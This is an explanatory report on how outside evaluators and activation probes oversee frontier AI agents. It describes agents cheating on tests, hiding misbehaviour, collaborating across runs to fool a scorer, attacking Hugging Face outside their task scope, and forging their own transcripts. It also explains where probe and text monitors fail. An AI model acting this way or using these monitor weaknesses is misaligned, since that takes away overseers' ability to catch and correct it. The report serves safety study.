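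METR's tests are also getting too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a separate research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR couldn't establish an upper bound, but it concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and a little extra evidence from Anthropic supported this conclusion.

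### When the agent cheats on the test

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also from June, shows how much can depend on reading the transcripts. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon. It does this by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

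$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a skilled person, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs.

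| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond others of its time. Any undetected cheating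 would have raised even the lowest estimate.

METR focused this evaluation on capability, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models, but it also commented on alignment. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught this and told METR. METR found that reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR gave part of the credit to OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought.

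The argument would be much weaker for a model with a clean record. Such a model might be better behaved, or it might have learned to evade detection. METR finds the second especially plausible because the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. In METR's view, a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine which is true, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". That could mean access to a developer's training records and monitoring logs, not necessarily to activations, since those records could also help show whether training had taught a model to hide misconduct.

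OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For the recent Claude evaluations, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR signed off on the final text. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of the models.

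Lack of permission doesn't fully explain why this work is black-box. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced three of them, on DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, without any involvement from the developer. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so METR could have examined the activations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without asking anyone. It evaluated their autonomous capabilities, as it did with the closed models, and the most direct way to find out whether an agent can complete a task is to let it try.

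### Assessing four companies at once

A pre-release evaluation can also come too late, since companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed companies rather than individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

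METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The report's central question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence on each.

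"Means" refers to the harmful actions that agents are capable of. To assess this, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also asked the companies how they used agents. On software projects where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program or finding security holes, agents completed work that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

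To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It rated each on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. METR also considered the incentives that training creates, the companies' own adversarial tests, and experiments with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. It put little weight on benchmarks of a model's tendencies or on staged demonstrations of misalignment.

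METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR did not measure goals inside the models, so "motive" here is a judgement about how agents behave and what might lead them to behave that way.

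Opportunity depends on whether the companies would catch an agent that tried. METR concluded that monitoring the reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Part of its evidence was information about the models' architecture, which indicated that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of sequential reasoning without writing them down. These models compute each token in a fixed number of layers, so if a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. METR also measured the models' performance without reasoning on four benchmarks.

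METR thus justified relying on the models' text with facts about their internals, which it got by asking the companies rather than by examining activations. The architecture limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but it does not guarantee that the written reasoning is honest. METR therefore also ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be and asked the companies what they had observed. It relied on the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could produce text that is easy to follow but a poor guide to what the model is doing.

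METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality. It judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. In its view, they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

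METR acknowledges that the project depended heavily on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left, perhaps because it disliked its private report. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

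### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

The Frontier Risk Report concerned what agents might do. Four months later, OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to study the incident in which a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three found over six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August.

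The investigators' two main sources were a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, each covering one agent's run. Both are text, and METR lists no activations, probes or other internal measurements among its main sources. The investigators also ran experiments, using about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI over the whole investigation.

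The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a specified security hole and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they shared a system for installing software packages. Some noticed traces of other agents there, and they used the system to build the message board. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

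Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But their messages and reasoning show that they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained the wrong way. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had no such check. The agents spent days on large joint projects to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these. They seem to have carried it out mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

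The transcripts with raw reasoning were valuable because they showed how individual agents decided to take part in the attack. Agents recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway. METR's account of the agents' purpose still relies partly on their own explanations, which can be unreliable, as the Mythos 5 case showed. Here METR could at least compare the agents' reasoning with what they told one another and what they did.

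Much of the misconduct was visible only across many runs. One agent coordinated work by hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 runs METR sampled at random, 9 had received work traceable to this agent, often through intermediaries. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time could flag an agent for joining in, but it would have trouble reconstructing a project on this scale.

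The investigation also exposed a weakness in any method that relies on transcripts. The agents researched ways to forge, edit or delete their own records, and some made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found successful forgeries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An October post in METR's *Updates* argues that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. A text monitor can't correct for a false record unless it can compare that record with another, or the agent reveals the forgery in its reasoning.

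The amount of text was another problem, because the investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and only six days on site. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The first batch of transcripts was also incomplete. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the team back to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data, and again to work with a more comprehensive set. Even that set lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

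OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. Readers must therefore trust METR's wording for some of the evidence about why the agents acted as they did. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

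### Reviewing a developer's own risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports start from an argument that Anthropic has already written. In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe in several of the remaining cases. It also lists some ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than it believes. A reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion.

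How well a reviewer can do this depends on what the developer provides. For the first of these reviews, in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It also used its own measurements of earlier Claude models, made for other purposes. METR said that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review, and that it expected verification to become more important.

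In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted version, and METR published reviews of two drafts, dated 11 February and 3 March. It also described the differences between the drafts, which let readers know which text it had assessed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the second draft, and promised to revise its review if any of the changes affected its opinion.

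In its May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed based solely on the evidence in Anthropic's report (METR, 2026). It agreed because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that Opus 4.6 was incapable of R&D in key domains. There were also no public reports of the model automating R&D in any of those domains. METR recommended that Anthropic improve its surveys of how staff use the models, including by using a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

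The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much more limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process. They had begun the work before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

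This arrangement limits how much weight METR could reasonably give to an interpretability result from Anthropic. If Anthropic reports that a probe found no sign of deception, a reviewer with only the report can check whether the result supports the conclusion, but can't rerun the probe, examine its training data, or find out how many other probes Anthropic tried first. A staff survey has the same limits, but METR could compare Anthropic's claims about R&D ability with its own tests, which need only an API. It has no comparable way to check a claim about a closed model's activations.

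METR has not published a rule for weighing interpretability results, but the Frontier Risk Report provides indirect evidence of how it treats them. METR does not list interpretability findings among the kinds of evidence for its conclusions on motive and monitoring, though they may have appeared in the company documents it read. It bases its stated case on incidents, tests of behaviour, experiments on written reasoning, and information about how companies build and monitor their models.

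### Working inside the companies

METR began testing monitoring systems with embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and another spent three weeks testing OpenAI's misalignment monitoring with a Redwood Research employee. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

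By the autumn, METR was also using high levels of access to study other questions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's R&D. METR had far more internal information for this assessment than for its API tests of Mythos 5.2, and it refers readers of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation to the assessment for its broader view.

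The extra information also affected METR's judgement of Anthropic's risk report. METR received a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had not tried to check any threshold in its API evaluation of Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

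But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This was more open than the silent redactions in the Frontier Risk Report, but outsiders still can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure which was right.

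Evaluators can work inside a company without having white-box access. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR lists access to the models, their raw reasoning and non-public information, but not to activations. In the Hugging Face investigation, the team was on OpenAI's premises but worked mainly from messages and transcripts. Activations would have been of little use in the assessment of R&D at Anthropic, because the question was how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

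## How probes read an agent's activations

METR's evidence was mostly text that agents had written. A probe is a small classifier that instead uses an agent's activations to score one property, such as whether the model is being deceptive. The score comes without a reason, whereas an activation verbaliser is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Google DeepMind has helped put probes into Gemini to catch misuse, and Anthropic has tested one on live Claude traffic.

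### Building a linear probe

A linear probe, the simplest kind, is trained on labelled examples. For a deception probe, these are cases where a model deceives and cases where it is honest, as alike as possible in every other way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a method that Apollo Research used in 2025 to produce such examples. The researchers give the model the same factual statement twice, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They ignore the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the..." but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. Any difference between the two sets of activations should then come from the instruction.

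The researchers run all the examples through the model and save the activations at one layer. In Llama 70B, that gives a vector $h$ of 8,192 numbers for each token. The probe has one weight for each of those numbers, which together form the vector $w$, and one extra constant, $b$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make this error as small as possible over all the examples, where $y$ is 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one:

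$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)\,\right]$$

A probe doesn't change the monitored model. It has thousands of weights and often only a few hundred training examples, so it can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights to reduce this risk.

Three activations are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose training has produced $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. For a token with activations $(0.9, 0.2, 0.6)$, the probe computes

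$$2 \times 0.9 - 1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.9$$

and $\sigma(0.9)$ is about 0.71. A very short reply of three tokens might look like this:

| Token | Activations | Raw score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Second | (0.1, 0.8, 0.4) | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Third | (1.5, 0.1, 1.0) | 2.4 | 0.92 |

The monitor averages the raw scores to get a single score for the reply, which is 0.63. As with a text monitor, the operator sets the alarm threshold using harmless cases. If 10 out of 1,000 harmless replies average above 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and this reply sets off an alarm. The sigmoid of 0.63 is 0.65, but this can't be read as a 65% chance that the reply is deceptive, because half of the training examples were deceptive and hardly any real replies are.

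### Many tokens and many layers

Averaging works badly on long texts. If the reply above went on for another 97 tokens that each scored −1.4, its average would drop to −1.34 and the alarm would not go off, despite the suspicious token. Taking the highest score would avoid this, because it would still be 2.4. But a long harmless text has more tokens that could get a stray high score, and one would be enough to cause a false alarm.

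An attention probe learns which tokens to count. The version in EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a post from an open research group, replaces the plain average with a learned attention layer. In its basic form, the probe has a second vector of weights, $q$, which determines how much each token matters, while $v$ does the scoring:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j a_j \,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

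The shares $a_j$ still add up to 1 over the whole text, so a few important tokens can have too little effect on the score of a very long prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by computing the weighted average separately for every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and using the highest. One odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm than if the probe used the highest single-token score, and a short attack stands out even in a prompt of a million tokens.

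Another variant reads several layers at once, because a property may be easier to read at one depth than at another and the builder doesn't know in advance which depth is best. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from every layer of Claude into one long vector and trained a single linear probe on it. On a fixed set of about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information, roughly 1.4% got past this probe. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

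Their probe also has to score a reply while Claude is still writing it, although the training labels apply to whole conversations. If a conversation turns harmful only near the end, ordinary training would push the probe to treat the innocent opening as suspicious too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$ at position $t$, and weight the training error at each position by

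$$u_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a lot of weight, so training penalizes it heavily. The averaging and the weighting each improved the probe on their own, and using both worked best.

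### Asking a question before reading

In all these designs, the probe depends on whatever the model represents while doing its work. A deceptive agent may be computing file paths when the probe reads its activations, which may then hold little trace of the deception. The monitor can instead add a question to the transcript and read the activations while the model processes the question. It can do this on a separate copy of the transcript, so that the question never enters the agent's own context. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) add a question after each tool call about whether the agent did anything the user had not requested. They use the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", which cancels out anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally.

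*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tests a similar idea called prompted probing, in which the model gets a description of the monitoring task before the probe reads its activations. Asking the model for an answer was a reasonable alternative when computing power was not limited, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data. Processing the task description takes extra computation, though much less than having a second model read the transcript from the beginning.

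### What Apollo's deception probes detected

Apollo's 2025 probes made this approach look promising. Apollo reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. The test sets included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation, both very different from the simple facts in the training data described above.

Part of that success came from features that often accompany deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Apollo's probes on replies that were false or sounded deceptive but deceived no one. One probe was trained on the paired instructions and the other on role-playing scenarios. Both flagged between 87% and 100% of harmless replies when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or reciting a line as an actor. With a higher threshold, the probes would raise fewer of these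 false alarms but would also miss any real deception that scored no higher than sarcasm.

Both probes did much better, with false-positive rates below 36%, when the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie, so they weren't just detecting lies in the text. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, the role-playing probe flagged 96% of replies and the paired-instruction probe only 4%, so the two probes had evidently learned different things, even though Apollo had trained both to detect deception in the same model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to some mixture of role-play, false statements and deception as a topic, and Apollo had acknowledged that its probes could react to the topic. These tests cover only two probes on one model, so they don't show that every deception probe has this flaw.

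Agents legitimately write fiction, invent test data and draft fake phishing emails for staff training. A probe that flags such work would be a seriously flawed monitor, because it would fill the review queue with false alarms.

Natarajan and colleagues studied what determines whether a probe works on new kinds of deception by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer 3%. With Apollo's default instructions, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. That is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

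Across ten datasets, the default probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but only because the researchers chose after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it, rather than look for a universal detector. This advice is sensible for a known threat, but it doesn't help much against an agent that deceives in a way nobody has thought of.

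When the researchers instead trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies within a dataset. Learning a rule that also works on other datasets is harder, and a near-perfect score on familiar data is very little evidence that a probe has done so.

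Giving the classifier more capacity doesn't necessarily solve this. Anthropic fine-tuned entire open-weight models to judge whether they had just lied, using the models' own lies from 12 settings. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on unfamiliar ones. Simply asking a larger model often worked better.

Labelling the examples is also a problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. They also discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured countries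 in more critical language, and the monitor missed this bias. The model might have been planning to conceal the bias, or training might just have given it a habit of writing that way. Someone building a probe has to label the case before knowing which is true, and if the label is wrong, a probe that reads the case correctly will appear to have made an error.

### Probes in commercial use

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's production work mainly targets misuse by users. Labels for misuse are easier to get, because experts can often judge from the text whether someone is asking for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, without knowing the model's beliefs or goals.

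The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation. A model computes its activations anyway when it answers a user or runs an agent, so a probe only has to multiply them by its weights and add up the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the savings for a 27-billion-parameter model, assuming 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. Reading every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. The monitored model itself would use about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports an even larger saving, by a factor of about a million, for probes that performed comparably to medium-sized text monitors.

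Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the written "constitution" that guides the production of their synthetic training data. In the version with a probe, the probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45.

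Cunningham and colleagues tried this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the complete system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, slightly more than the 0.036% refused by an earlier system with two text classifiers. The new system used about an eighth as much compute as the earlier one, and about a fortieth as much as having a Haiku-sized text classifier read everything.

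The evidence on security is good but less precise. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. Nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Testers had found five serious vulnerabilities in the earlier two-stage system over 569,000 attempts. At that rate they would have found one or two in the new system, so one is too few to tell whether the probe made it harder to break. Tests on the fixed set of attacks give better evidence for combining the probe with a text classifier. Their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, and together they let through fewer attacks than either alone.

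Google DeepMind's probes look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them only on short texts and then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, with the harmful request hidden in large amounts of code. They also had Gemini rewrite short attacks as stories. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text of the prompts.

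| Monitor | False alarms, short everyday prompts | False alarms, long everyday prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
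| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The first two probes were useless on long prompts, which a test on short prompts would not have revealed. Changing how the probe combined its tokens almost eliminated the problem. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked. It missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training took 22 times the computing resources. The three probes in the table missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Flash. Two other designs missed 4% and 14% of these attacks, fewer than Flash, but raised false alarms on 44% and 14% of long everyday prompts, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

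They also combined a probe with Flash, but in a different way from Anthropic. A very low or very high probe score is final, and Flash reads only the prompts in between. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower measured error than Flash. The error bars overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but the cost saving is large either way.

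These projects show that a probe can run on a commercial model with almost no extra computation, but not that it would catch an agent sabotaging its own task. The Gemini probes read only the input, and an agent can start misbehaving after an innocent request.

### The cost of a two-stage system

The same arrangement could still make agent monitoring cheaper. If a service runs $N$ steps and the probe passes a fraction $f$ of them to a text monitor, the total cost is

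$$C = N\,(c_{\text{probe}} + f\,c_{\text{text}})$$

where $c_{\text{probe}}$ and $c_{\text{text}}$ are the costs of checking one step. Take the earlier example of 1,000,000 steps, 100 of them bad, and a text monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the text monitor costs one cent per step, reading everything costs $10,000. If a probe with negligible cost passes on 5.5% of steps, as Anthropic's did with its traffic, the text monitor reads 55,000 steps for $550.

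Filtering steps with the probe loses some recall, because the text monitor never reads what the probe discards. If the probe passes on 95 of the 100 bad steps and the text monitor catches 80% of those, it catches 76, compared with 80 if it had read everything. False alarms could fall much further. If the text monitor still flags 1% of the harmless steps it reads, it produces about 550 false alarms instead of 9,999. Reviewers who spend five minutes on each alarm, true or false, then need about 52 hours instead of 840.

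That last figure is optimistic. The harmless steps that a probe flags may also be the ones that a text monitor tends to flag wrongly, so its false-positive rate on them would be well above 1%. However, the operator could spend some of the saving on a better text monitor. For the original $10,000, it could pay about 18 cents for each step the probe flags.

The probe's recall matters most. If it sent only 57 of the 100 bad steps to the text monitor, the whole system would catch about 45. An operator can check for missed bad steps by sending the text monitor a random sample of the steps that the probe discarded, but the sample would have to be large because bad steps are so rare.

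### Probes on agents that use tools

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested probes on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, as the models worked through tasks with tools. The probes used the average of the activations over the last 32 tokens before each possible tool call. One probe predicted whether the step required a tool, and another whether the call would be low, medium or high risk. A monitor could use such predictions to hold up an action before it runs. A text monitor, such as the auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, can also do this, but only after the model has written the call.

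The first probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, on data with roughly equal numbers of steps that did and didn't need a tool. In a replay with GPT-OSS, it flagged about three quarters of the cases where the model should have called a tool but didn't. The probe might help a company find out why its agent fails, but at this accuracy it would raise far too many false alarms to work as a security monitor.

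The risk probe's accuracy was 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, only slightly above the 89% and 87% or so that a monitor would have scored by always answering "low", because most tool calls in the test were low risk. Its results on high-risk calls are more informative. It identified 49 of GPT-OSS's 69 and 61 of Gemma's 89. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using keywords, and some of the probe's most important features concerned passwords and logging in. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise topics that tend to come with risky calls, a milder version of the problem with Apollo's probes.

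They could look for such features because their probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model then wrote short descriptions of some of these features. The conversion made the alarms easier to inspect but less accurate than those from probes on the raw activations, tested on the same kind of data. On a different set of tool-use tasks, the tool-need probe still matched the correct answer on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The risk probe transferred less well, and Tatsat and Shater conclude that thresholds need recalibrating for a new set of tools.

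*AgentDecept* (2026) studies agents that falsify, conceal or equivocate under pressure, which is closer to the misconduct a safety monitor is supposed to catch. The agents in the main probe test ran on Gemini, whose activations aren't public, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

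Anyone who has the text can replay a transcript this way, but doing so loses most of a probe's advantages. The probe reads how GLM represents Gemini's words, not how Gemini produced them, so it can't detect anything Gemini left out of the transcript. It also takes significant compute, because GLM has to process the whole text.

### When the model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model, so even a small update can make it unreliable, whereas a text monitor can read a new model's transcripts straight away. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes again.

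Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all the updates, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. An operator who checked only the refusal probe after an update could easily miss damage to the others.

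The updated models usually still contained the information. New probes that Duan trained on them recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the relevant direction in the activations. In a smaller set of tests, Duan realigned the activations without labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A company that fine-tunes its model every few weeks may therefore not need to collect new labelled examples each time, but it does have to check its probes.

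Transferring a probe to a new model with a different number of layers or longer vectors is harder, because the old weights may not fit. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes running both models on the same reference texts and describing every other activation relative to the activations those texts produce. The old probe can then read the new model after one pass over the reference texts, without retraining or new labels. Setting this up still requires access to the new model's activations, and measuring how well the transferred probe works requires labelled examples from the new model.

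## What activations reveal that a transcript does not

Suppose an evaluator asks two models whether they think their task is a test. Both answer no and their transcripts are identical, but only one is lying. A text monitor has to give both the same score, however capable it is, because it receives the same input for each. The models' activations can differ, so a white-box monitor might be able to tell them apart.

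*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that a monitor that reads activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. A log of tool calls settles whether an agent deleted a file, but may not settle why it did so. Real transcripts are also rarely identical, so a transcript monitor can often pick up hints from the wording.

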